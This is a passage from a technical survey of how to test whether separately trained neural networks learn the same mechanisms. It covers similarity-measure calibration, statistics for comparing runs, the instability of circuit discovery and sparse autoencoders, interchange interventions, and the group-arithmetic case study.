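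The two distortions add up. An example on the project page compares two unrelated representations on only 128 inputs. Width alone gives a CKA of 0.669, and searching many layer pairs adds 0.156, for a total of 0.825.

The search for matching neurons has the same problem. Suppose a researcher compares one neuron with 1,000 unrelated neurons in another network and keeps the highest correlation. If the chance correlations are roughly independent, the highest one averages about 3.24/√n, where n is the number of inputs. That is 0.32 with 100 inputs and 0.03 with 10,000.

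Runs of a single recipe have the same width and depth, so both distortions raise every pair's score by a similar amount. This can make the runs look more alike than they are, but it doesn't create a trend. A false trend is more likely in comparisons between models of different sizes, because larger models are usually both wider and deeper.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the representations in AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models grow, the distances they assign between inputs become more alike. The claim concerns representations rather than mechanisms, and it covers a far wider population of models than the runs of one training recipe.

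Gröger and colleagues tested the claim on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They gave the captions to 12 language models and the images to 17 vision models. For each of the 204 model pairs, they took the highest similarity score across all pairs of layers. Then they calculated how strongly these scores correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | After calibration |
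|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of the 100 nearest neighbors | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbor overlap barely changed, while the trends in the global measures shrank by about half or more. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure. Vision and language models therefore share some global structure, but this test gives little evidence that they share more of it as they improve.

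The agreement on neighbors did not extend to exact distances. After calibration, a version of CKA that considers only very close inputs was at chance level for most pairs of networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one because networks can agree on neighbors without agreeing on distances.

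They add that representational similarity has no true scale to check the results against, so their calibrated scores can provide evidence of convergence but can't prove it. According to the project page, calibration doesn't correct for a poor choice of inputs or a biased choice of models, and global convergence might still appear in larger models or other settings.

### Later tests of the two hypotheses

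With 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1%, which is not very local. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbors among 15 million inputs, and the overlap between a vision model's neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a collection that large, a car's nearest neighbor may be another car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbors with the size of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

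They also used the agreement between two models of the same kind as an upper reference. Vision models ranked all the distances between inputs similarly, with correlations of about 0.82 between models from different families and 0.95 within a family. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models on this measure, but 83–92% on CKA. A pair of models may therefore score close to the upper reference on one measure and far below it on another.

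Shi and colleagues found that the typical overlap between vision and language models fell by about 73% for every tenfold increase in the number of inputs. They attribute such drops partly to scale. The overlap fell by only about 2% for four pairs of Pythia-410M models with different seeds. This suggests that models trained with the same recipe agree on details that vision and language models don't share, although four pairs are a small sample.

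You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tested whether the surviving agreement is only local. For each model, they connected all the inputs with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that links them, and then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also rose with model size after calibration. The scores dropped when the shared links also had to match in length, and a moderately strict requirement left only about 6% of the original agreement. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

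Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbor. The tree measure therefore mostly reflects local agreement and is weaker evidence of global agreement than it appears.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the calibration. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the threshold for the best layer pair follows the highest of these levels. If that level grows faster with model size than the raw score, calibration can remove or reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, while in Pythia it barely changed it, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction in all four families tested. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge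 globally, and researchers should choose the layers before seeing the scores when they can.

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues tested eleven families of models on images of galaxies and measurements of their light. Models that better predicted physical properties, such as a galaxy's mass, also agreed more on neighbors, but they did not agree more on global structure. This supports the Aristotelian version on data very different from captions and photographs.

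Some objections concern the Platonic interpretation rather than the measurements. *Reality and Practice* accepts that representations are converging but argues that the mathematics only compares relations between inputs and so gives no reason to believe in an ideal reality behind them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

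All these comparisons involve fewer models than the number of pairs suggests. The 204 pairs come from 12 language models and 17 vision models, so a trend across capability is based on 12 language models from only three families, not 204 independent observations. Shi and colleagues had only three sizes of LLaMA-1, which can be ranked in only six ways, so even a perfect trend has a p-value of at least 1/6.

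### Ten runs and 45 pairs

Ten runs form 45 pairs but are still only ten independent draws from the population. Each run belongs to nine pairs, so one unusual run affects nine scores.

Suppose a researcher compares ten runs and all 45 pairs have the same mechanism. The first run identifies the mechanism, so only the other nine count as evidence of how common it is. At 95% confidence, the lower bound on the share of runs with that mechanism is 0.05^(1/9), or about 72%. At that share, two runs could match as little as 51% of the time. Treating the 45 pairs as independent successes would incorrectly put the lower bound on the chance of a match at 94%.

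Similarity scores have the same problem. If most of the variation comes from some runs being generally more typical than others, treating the pairs as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about √(n − 1) for n runs, which is 3 for ten runs and nearly 5 for 25. Adding runs narrows both the naive and the correct interval, but the naive one narrows faster, so it understates the uncertainty by a larger factor.

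Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in some of their experiments by using each run in only one pair. This makes the pairs independent, so the exact Clopper–Pearson interval applies. They called agreement reliable if the one-sided lower bound was above 90%, which requires at least 29 agreeing pairs, or 58 runs.

They applied this to small linear networks trained to reproduce their inputs. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs met their CKA criterion at any finite amount of data, and none of 500 did with unlimited data. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more training examples. Using each run in only one pair is practical when training takes so little compute, but ten large runs would give only five pairs.

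### A naive and a corrected interval

A researcher who wants to use all the pairs can resample runs instead. Suppose nine of ten runs are alike and one is unusual. The 36 pairs of similar runs each score 0.8, and the nine pairs that include the unusual run score 0.4. The average is (36 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.4)/45 = 0.72.

The naive method is to treat the 45 scores as independent. Their standard deviation is 0.162, so the standard error is 0.162/√45 = 0.024, and the 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.77.

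The jackknife leaves out one run at a time, with all nine of its pairs, and recalculates the average. Without the unusual run, the average is 0.800. Without any one of the others, it is 0.711. The standard error comes from how much these ten averages differ from their mean, 0.72:

√[(9/10) × ((0.800 − 0.72)² + 9 × (0.711 − 0.72)²)] = 0.08.

For ten runs, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, which gives 0.54 to 0.90. This is nearly four times as wide as the naive interval.

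The bootstrap is an alternative. The researcher draws ten runs at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed, and averages the scores of all pairs among them. They leave out pairs that match a run with a copy of itself, because those would score a meaningless 1. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval.

| Method | What it treats as independent | 95% interval |
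|---|---|---|
| Naive | 45 pairs | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| Jackknife | 10 runs | 0.54 to 0.90 |
| Bootstrap | 10 runs | 0.58 to 0.80 |

The bootstrap interval can't go above 0.80 here because no pair scored higher. About 35% of resamples (0.9¹⁰) leave out the unusual run. With so few runs, both corrected intervals are approximate, but both show that the naive one is far too narrow. If all the scores are identical, neither method works and the researcher needs the exact bound for agreeing runs.

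### When the same inputs test every run

Many studies test several runs on the same set of inputs, which produces a table with a row for each run and a column for each input. The average could change if the researcher drew new runs or new inputs.

Suppose five runs answer the same 1,000 questions with an average accuracy of 80%. The runs' underlying accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The questions vary much more in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The variance of the average, in squared percentage points, is then

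2²/5 + 30²/1,000 + 696/5,000 ≈ 1.84,

where 696 is the variance that neither the run nor the question explains. The standard error is about 1.4 points. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent would give less than 0.6. Using 100,000 questions would only reduce the correct figure to 0.9, because the study would still have only five runs.

Sellam and colleagues introduced the multi-bootstrap for this situation along with their 25 BERT models. It resamples both sides of the table:

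1. Draw as many runs as the study has, with repeats allowed.
2. Draw as many test inputs as the study has, also with repeats allowed.
3. Average the results for the chosen runs on the chosen inputs, using the same inputs for every run.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

If two recipes share starting points, as when a researcher continues training each of five networks in two ways, the researcher draws starting points and keeps both versions of each, so that differences between starting points largely cancel out. If the recipes have separate runs, the researcher draws runs for each recipe separately but uses the same inputs for both.

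Bootstrapping inputs inflates neighbor overlap because a sample can contain the same input twice, and the two copies are each other's nearest neighbors in every network. To avoid this, the researcher can leave out blocks of inputs in turn, as the jackknife does with runs.

### Checkpoints, heads and neurons

The checkpoints of one training run share starting weights and early training data, and the run's attention heads and neurons adapt to one another as they develop. If the run is unusual, many of its checkpoints, heads and neurons may be unusual in the same way, so they are repeated measurements of one draw from the population of training runs.

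A standard formula from survey research shows how much this matters. If each of R runs supplies m measurements, and two measurements from the same run have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

Rm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Ten BERT-Base runs have 144 attention heads each, or 1,440 in total. If the correlation between heads of the same run is 0.1, the 1,440 heads provide as much information as about 94 independent heads. If the correlation is 0.5, they provide as much as about 20. If the heads of each run were perfectly correlated, there would be only ten independent measurements.

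The simplest solution is to reduce each run to one number, such as the share of its heads that pass a test, and analyse those numbers. For scores of how stable attention heads are across runs, the researcher should likewise resample runs rather than heads.

Another option is a statistical model that includes the grouping. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) studied how quickly models learn a skill once researchers restore the training signal they had withheld. They branched 312 runs from checkpoints of 27 source runs, so their analysis gave each source run its own starting level, known as a random intercept, to allow for similarities between branches of the same source.

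## Checking the method that identifies the mechanism

Two training runs can seem to have produced different mechanisms when only the results of the analysis differ. Researchers usually find circuits and features with an automated search whose result depends on the prompts, the settings and often the search's own random seed. If the search returns a different circuit each time it is run on the same network, finding different circuits in two networks is no evidence that the networks differ.

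### Repeating the method on one network

The remedy is to run the method several times on each network and compare the spread within networks with the spread between them. Suppose a researcher has five training runs and searches each one for a circuit ten times, with a fresh sample of prompts each time. On a single network, the size of the circuit varies from search to search with a standard deviation of 4 edges (connections between components). The average sizes for the five networks have a standard deviation of 1.5. Noise in the search would by itself give these averages a standard deviation of 4/√10 ≈ 1.26, so the best estimate of the real spread between networks is

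√(1.5² − 1.26²) ≈ 0.8 edges.

Even this may be noise, because five identical networks would show averages at least this far apart about a quarter of the time. If the researcher had searched each network only once, the five sizes would have had a standard deviation of about 4.1 edges. Nearly all of that variation would have come from the method, but it would have looked like differences between the networks.

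Circuit size works for this comparison because it doesn't depend on how the components are numbered. Researchers can't simply count the edges that two runs' circuits share, because the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. When both circuits come from the same network, researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

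The repeats should vary everything that could have differed by chance, including the method's own seed, because reusing one seed can create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a study that matched features between adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They learned from the team that made the autoencoders that all of them had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this. If McCann's autoencoders also shared a seed, that could explain the puzzling finding that feature directions from different Pythia runs matched before any rotation.

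### How much circuit discovery varies

Most automated methods begin by scoring every edge. To score an edge exactly, a researcher runs the network on a prompt, replaces the signal along that edge with the signal from an altered prompt, and measures how much the output changes. This takes a separate calculation for every edge and prompt, so researchers often use edge attribution patching, which estimates the scores from gradients. They then average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

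*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the noise at each step. In GPT-2 Small, even the exact score of an edge varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the gradient shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but selecting edges with a cut-off magnifies what remains, because a small error can change whether an edge is kept.

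They then repeated the whole search 100 times on resampled prompts, for three simple language tasks in GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2. The average overlap between circuits from the same network was 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 14. Overlap was higher, about 0.8, when they drew new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. Circuits from the Llama models varied more than those from GPT-2 Small, so the problem may be worse in larger models.

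Changing the settings had a larger effect. On a task about predicting a later year, two variants of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the same Llama model. The circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either.

Some choices that affect the result are easy to overlook. ACDC, a widely used method, works backwards from the last layer and removes edges that seem not to matter. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC, usually regarded as deterministic, finds substantially different circuits when only the order in which it visits the heads within each layer changes. This could happen if two heads do the same job, because removing whichever comes first does no harm but makes the other essential.

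*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analyst's choices on one model and one task and compared the resulting circuits with random circuits of the same size. The instability score was 0.27 for the discovered circuits and 0.42 for the random ones. Circuit discovery therefore gives some information about the network, but much less than a single clean diagram suggests.

Méloux and colleagues suggest a mean overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. *CIRCUS* (2026) instead repeats the search under many settings, records how often each edge appears, and sorts the edges into a core, a contingent group and noise. The frequencies depend on which settings the researcher includes, so a study of several training runs should use the same settings for every run.

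### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of repetition to provide a guarantee. Its main experiments looked for the neurons an image network uses to recognise a class such as crocodiles, starting from 50 pictures of that class. The procedure has four steps.

1. Delete each picture with probability 60%, which leaves about 20.
2. Run an ordinary circuit-finding method on the remaining pictures.
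3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each neuron appears in the circuit.
4. Keep a neuron if the counts show, with high confidence, that it would appear more than 95% of the time. Rule it out if it would be absent more than 95% of the time, and otherwise make no decision.

They proved with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one picture would not change the procedure's decision to keep or rule out a neuron. In language tasks, the guarantee covered up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. To achieve that, the procedure deleted each prompt with probability 99%, so the method ran on an average of one prompt at a time.

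Anani and colleagues also repeated the entire procedure 40 times for 100 classes, changing the procedure's random seed but not retraining the network. The mean overlap between repeats was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. This high agreement is unsurprising, because every repeat analysed the same network with the same pictures and averaged over 1,000 random subsets. The 0.973 is not comparable with the 0.56 reported by Méloux and colleagues, who changed the sample of prompts between repeats.

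A stable circuit can also be wrong, since a method that always returned the same ten neurons would have an overlap of 1 even if they were the wrong ones. On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits identified their class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for uncertified ones and 78% for the full network. But the test showed each circuit only pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always predicted that class would have scored 100%.

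Certification can remove one source of false differences in a universality study. If the certified circuits of two runs still differ in a property that doesn't depend on numbering, the choice of pictures is less likely to be the cause.

### Autoencoders that differ only in their seed

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because training one is itself a random process. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the activations of one language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the autoencoders' starting weights.

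Each feature of an autoencoder has an input direction, which determines when the feature activates, and an output direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximise the total similarity, once for the input directions and once for the output directions. They called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

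Some unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description could usually tell which texts would activate it. The closest feature in the other autoencoder was unrelated. A researcher who trained one autoencoder on each of two networks could find this feature in only one of the autoencoders and wrongly conclude that only one network represents it.

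*PhysSAE* (2026) avoids this mistake with a nested design. It trains three autoencoders on each of its networks, which solve physics equations. Features from autoencoders on the same network matched poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35, so a poor match between networks would have been weak evidence that the networks differed. But a measure of causal localisation was stable across networks with different seeds. The networks could therefore share one property even though the method couldn't produce a consistent list of their features.

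Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made a similar check on a method that analyses weights instead of activity. The method splits a network's weights into many simple pieces that add up to the original, so that, as far as possible, only a few are needed for any given input. Each piece has an input direction and an output direction. The researchers compared two decompositions of one small language model by finding each piece's best match in the other decomposition and averaging the cosine similarities of these matches. They also tested transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input.

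| What they compared between two seeds of the method | Average best-match cosine |
|---|---|
| Pieces of the weights, input directions | 0.52 |
| Pieces of the weights, output directions | 0.48 |
| The same directions before the method had trained | 0.13 |
| Transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output | 0.61 to 0.81 |

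The untrained decompositions are the null baseline. The trained decompositions agree with each other much more than the untrained ones do, but they are far from identical, so the ceiling on agreement between two training runs is only about 0.5 when this method is used to compare them.

### A poor method or no unique answer

Such instability may arise because each network has one correct set of circuits and features, which current methods find only roughly. Or many different decompositions may describe the network equally well, and each run of the method returns one of them.

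Several results suggest that poor methods may account for some of the apparent differences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method called CEAP, which found more consistent circuits than its predecessor across four samples of 1,000 prompts. These circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the older method's did, so the gain didn't come from choosing stable but irrelevant edges. Paulo and Belrose found that training autoencoders for longer increased the share of features they had in common. They also found more agreement with an older autoencoder design, and earlier studies of GPT-2 using that design had reported that over 90% of features matched.

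Other evidence suggests that better methods won't remove all the differences between autoencoders trained with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the same network activity and found that about 35% of features appeared in only one of the nine. The share fell as they added seeds, but their fitted curve levelled off above zero. Larger autoencoders also agreed less than smaller ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up a network's activity in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses.

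Bushnaq and colleagues take a similar view. They suspect that networks learn so easily because many good solutions exist, and that there may likewise be a space of equally faithful decompositions. They would like different seeds to agree but care more about whether a decomposition accurately describes the computation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts more weight on agreement because researchers have no list of the real features to check against, but they can check whether two runs of the method agree. If the runs disagree, at least one has failed to find the one true set of features.

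Méloux and colleagues caution that instability alone can't show whether the cause is noise or the lack of a unique answer, since both produce it. A researcher can investigate by improving the method, for example with more prompts or longer training. If the overlap then moves towards 1, the instability was mostly noise. If it levels off below 1 while every result passes the same tests, several descriptions may be equally valid.

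If there is no unique decomposition, a claim that two runs have "the same features" is partly a claim about the method, and the researcher should choose a coarser criterion. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests comparing the regions of activity that sets of features cover. When a feature fails to reappear under a new autoencoder seed, the new autoencoder may still cover the same region with a different set of directions. Two training runs might likewise agree on regions even if their individual features differ.

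The choice of prompts also complicates identifying circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different sentence templates for the same task lead to systematically different circuits, and that models can run several algorithms side by side. So different circuits found in one network may all be real. Rival explanations can also fit the same networks, as happened with group arithmetic.

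### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is the transplant test mentioned in earlier sections. It checks a specific proposal about which components carry a quantity, so it depends less on the search that produced the proposal. He and colleagues used it on their parity networks, which have six hidden units and read strings of six binary digits. To test whether a set of units S carries the running parity, they did the following.

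1. The network reads three digits, such as 1, 0, 0. This is the base. It contains an odd number of 1s.
2. The network separately reads another three digits, such as 1, 1, 0. This is the donor. It contains an even number of 1s, and the researchers record the values of the units in S.
3. They return to the base and overwrite the units in S with the recorded values, leaving the other units alone.
4. The network reads three more digits, such as 0, 1, 0, and gives its answer.
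5. The base and the final digits contain two 1s in total, so the unaltered answer would be "even". The donor and the final digits contain three. The intervention succeeds if the network answers "odd".

Each of the three parts has eight possible strings, which makes 512 combinations. He and colleagues calculated the success rate of every set of units across all 512, then looked for the smallest set with a rate above 90%. The base and donor have the same parity in half of the combinations, so even an intervention that changes nothing succeeds about half the time. A success rate of 60% would therefore be weak evidence that a set carries the parity.

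Because they tried every set on every combination, a faulty search or an unlucky sample of strings can't explain why some of the 30 networks needed two units and others three or four. The networks' circuits therefore do differ in size at the 90% threshold.

A successful intervention still doesn't identify the whole algorithm. The flipper would pass this test with its on/off value and the counter with its total, because either value determines whether the answer is odd. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a test that would give different results for the two algorithms, such as checking whether any unit responds differently to a total of 1 than to a total of 3.

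### Claims near a threshold

He and colleagues also tested five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed. Each model had to complete a sentence with the right name, as in the earlier example about John and Mary. The researchers transplanted the outputs of attention heads at the last word from a donor sentence into a base sentence that required a different answer. In every model, exactly one pair of heads had a success rate above 90%. Different thresholds for the success rate lead to different conclusions about the same five models.

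| Seed | Success rate of the best pair | Heads needed at 90% | At 95% | At 98% | Interventions to certify that two heads suffice at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 528 |
| 49 | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 43,756 |
| 81 | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 391 |
| 343 | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 72,728 |
| 777 | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 656 |

The models have the same head count at thresholds of 90% and 98%, but different counts at 95%. The success rates of their best pairs differ by only seven percentage points, but a threshold between those rates makes the counts differ by one head. In another test, one model's count went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, while its accuracy stayed almost constant. Researchers should therefore report the success rates as well as the counts, and say whether the conclusion holds at a different threshold.

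The last column shows that claims near a threshold also take more interventions to establish. After n interventions, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about 0.3/√n. A simple test can show with 95% confidence that a rate is above 90% if the gap between the rate and the threshold is larger than 1.645 × 0.3/√n. For seed 81, the gap is 7.5 points, so about 43 interventions are enough. For seed 343, the gap is 0.5 points, which is 15 times smaller, so the test needs 15² = 225 times as many interventions, or about 9,700. The actual numbers are higher because He and colleagues also allowed for the search over many sets of heads and for stopping at any time. They kept a running score and accepted the claim when it reached 20, much like the sequential test for training runs.

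The more common practice is to measure every candidate on a fixed batch of prompts and accept the claim if any candidate passes. This often leads to accepting false claims, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. When He and colleagues made the claim false by setting the threshold half a point above the best candidate's true rate, the claim was still accepted 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

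More interventions make the result for one network more reliable, but they can't replace more training runs. All five GPT-2 models need two heads at the 90% threshold, so the lower bound on the share of models that do is 55%. A million more interventions on each model would not change that bound. The parity networks' success rates have no sampling error, but the interval for the share of networks that need exactly three units is still 44% to 80%.

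He and colleagues went on to larger models and certified that recalling a country's capital takes exactly two heads in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and exactly three in the versions with 0.5 billion and 3 billion. Ruling out every pair of heads in the largest model took 331,456 interventions. With only one training run of each size, nobody can tell whether size or chance explains the difference.

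### Comparing networks without naming the mechanism

Interchange interventions can only test an interpretation that someone has proposed. Sun and Toneva's method, Congruity, tests whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying what it is. It is based on the idea that if two networks implement the same algorithm, one should be hard to distinguish from a modified version of the other.

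In each round, the researcher makes two variants of network A by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task, and makes two variants of network B in the same way. They then check whether the internal activity of one variant of A is closer to that of the other variant of A or to that of a variant of B, and repeat the check starting from B. Closeness means how well a linear map can translate one network's activity into the other's.

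If the networks work differently, each variant should be closest to its own sibling. If they work alike, the sibling should win only about half the time. With s wins for the sibling in n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round has two checks, so 20 rounds give 40. The score is 0 if the sibling wins all 40, 0.5 if it wins 30, and 1 if it wins 20.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on the 600 networks whose algorithms they had written themselves, and networks with the same algorithm scored high. They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on the name-completion task. Earlier studies had found one circuit across the Pythia models and a different one in GPT-2. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those studies. However, two of the Pythia models also had raised scores with one GPT-2 model each, and the reason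 is unclear.

The method doesn't avoid the problem of unstable circuits, because the researcher must already know which components lie outside the circuit. If the circuit leaves out something important, the variants may no longer use the original mechanism. The variants must also differ enough from the original network. If they are nearly identical to it, the sibling will always be the closer match, and even two runs with the same algorithm will score close to 0. Before using this method on training seeds, researchers should check that it gives high scores to separately trained networks known to share an algorithm.

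### Correcting the mechanism share for errors

Even a good method sometimes gives the wrong verdict. Its sensitivity is the fraction of networks with the mechanism that it correctly identifies. Its false-positive rate is the fraction of networks without the mechanism in which it wrongly reports one. If *p* is the true mechanism share, the share that the method reports will on average be

reported share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate.

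Rearranging this gives

*p* = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Suppose the method has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and it reports the mechanism in 51 of 60 runs, or 85%. The corrected share is (0.85 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 94%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected share is 73.4% to 92.9%. Applying the same correction to both ends gives 80% to 103%, and the researcher would report the upper end as 100%. The study seems to refute a claim that 95% of runs have the mechanism if the researcher skips the correction, but the claim remains possible after it.

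False positives inflate the share of runs in which the method reports the mechanism. Suppose the method never misses the mechanism but reports it in 30% of networks that lack it. If it reports the mechanism in all 59 runs, the lower bound on the reported share is 95%, but the corrected bound on the true share is (0.95 − 0.30)/0.70, or 93%. Supporting a true share of at least 95% would take 85 runs, all with the mechanism reported, instead of 59.

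A small loss of sensitivity can also cause a study that allows no exceptions to fail. If every run has the mechanism but the method misses it 2% of the time, the chance that all 59 runs test positive is only 30%. Repeating the method can help if its errors are independent. If each result has a 90% chance of being correct, the majority of three repeats is correct 97% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the method gives the same wrong result for the same network every time.

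To measure the method's error rates, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know, such as those Sun and Toneva built. A small set gives only rough estimates. If the method identifies the mechanism in 18 of 20 known cases, its sensitivity could be from 68% to 99%. In the example with 51 of 60 runs, that uncertainty alone means the corrected share could be from 85% to 100%. Hand-built networks may also be easier to classify than trained ones, which would make the method look more accurate than it is.

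The formula assumes that the error rates are the same in the known networks and the new ones. This is doubtful when the method classifies networks by a threshold, because a network just below the threshold is far more likely to be misclassified than one far below it. A researcher can calculate the share twice, once counting all the borderline runs as having the mechanism and once counting them all as lacking it.

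## A worked case: networks trained on group arithmetic

Group arithmetic is a family of small, exact mathematical tasks. Researchers have trained more than a thousand networks on these tasks since 2023 and still describe the mechanism in different ways. The mechanism should be easier to identify here than for most other tasks, because most of the networks have a single hidden layer, researchers can test them on every possible input, and mathematicians have understood the tasks for over a century. Throughout the studies, researchers have tried to determine whether every network learns the same mechanism.

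### Two small tasks

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). With a modulus of n, the numbers run from 0 to n − 1 and then start again. A network takes two numbers as input, scores every possible answer, and outputs the one with the highest score.

Permutation composition means combining two shuffles into one. Take four cards in the order 1 2 3 4. One shuffle swaps the first and third cards, and another reverses the whole row. Swapping and then reversing gives 4 1 2 3, while reversing and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1, so the order matters. The network takes two shuffles as input and must output the single shuffle with the same effect. Five cards have 120 shuffles, which makes 14,400 possible pairs. S₅ is the set of all shuffles of five cards, and S₆ is the set for six.

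Both tasks use a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. One element changes nothing when combined with any other, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Researchers train networks on some of the pairs and test them on the rest. The networks often memorise the training pairs first and only much later start to answer the others correctly, a delay called grokking.

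### The trigonometric algorithm

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how small transformers add numbers modulo 113. As Chughtai and colleagues describe it, the network turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs with a school identity,

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

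and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. If k is 1, the numbers on either side of the correct answer score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. Different wrong answers score high at each frequency, and only the correct answer scores 1 at all of them.

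McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies out of a possible 56. They add that such early studies relied on representative networks from a few seeds. The choice of frequencies shows why the equivalence criterion matters. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 frequencies, so if each run picked five at random, two runs would almost never match on frequencies, even if every run used the trigonometric algorithm.

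### From angles to matrices

Chughtai and colleagues extended the algorithm to every finite group. Their version uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one set for each frequency. S₅ has six basic representations besides the trivial one, which gives every shuffle the same value. The smallest of the six, the sign representation, assigns +1 to shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

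The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c.

If c is correct, undoing it after ab changes nothing. The product is then the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

In one closely examined S₅ network, the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation together explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the standard representation of the product from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for guessing.

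"A Toy Model of Universality" tests universality by training networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, which gives the 14 recipes and 56 runs discussed earlier. It argues for weak but not strong universality because every network used the same algorithm, but the choice of representations varied.

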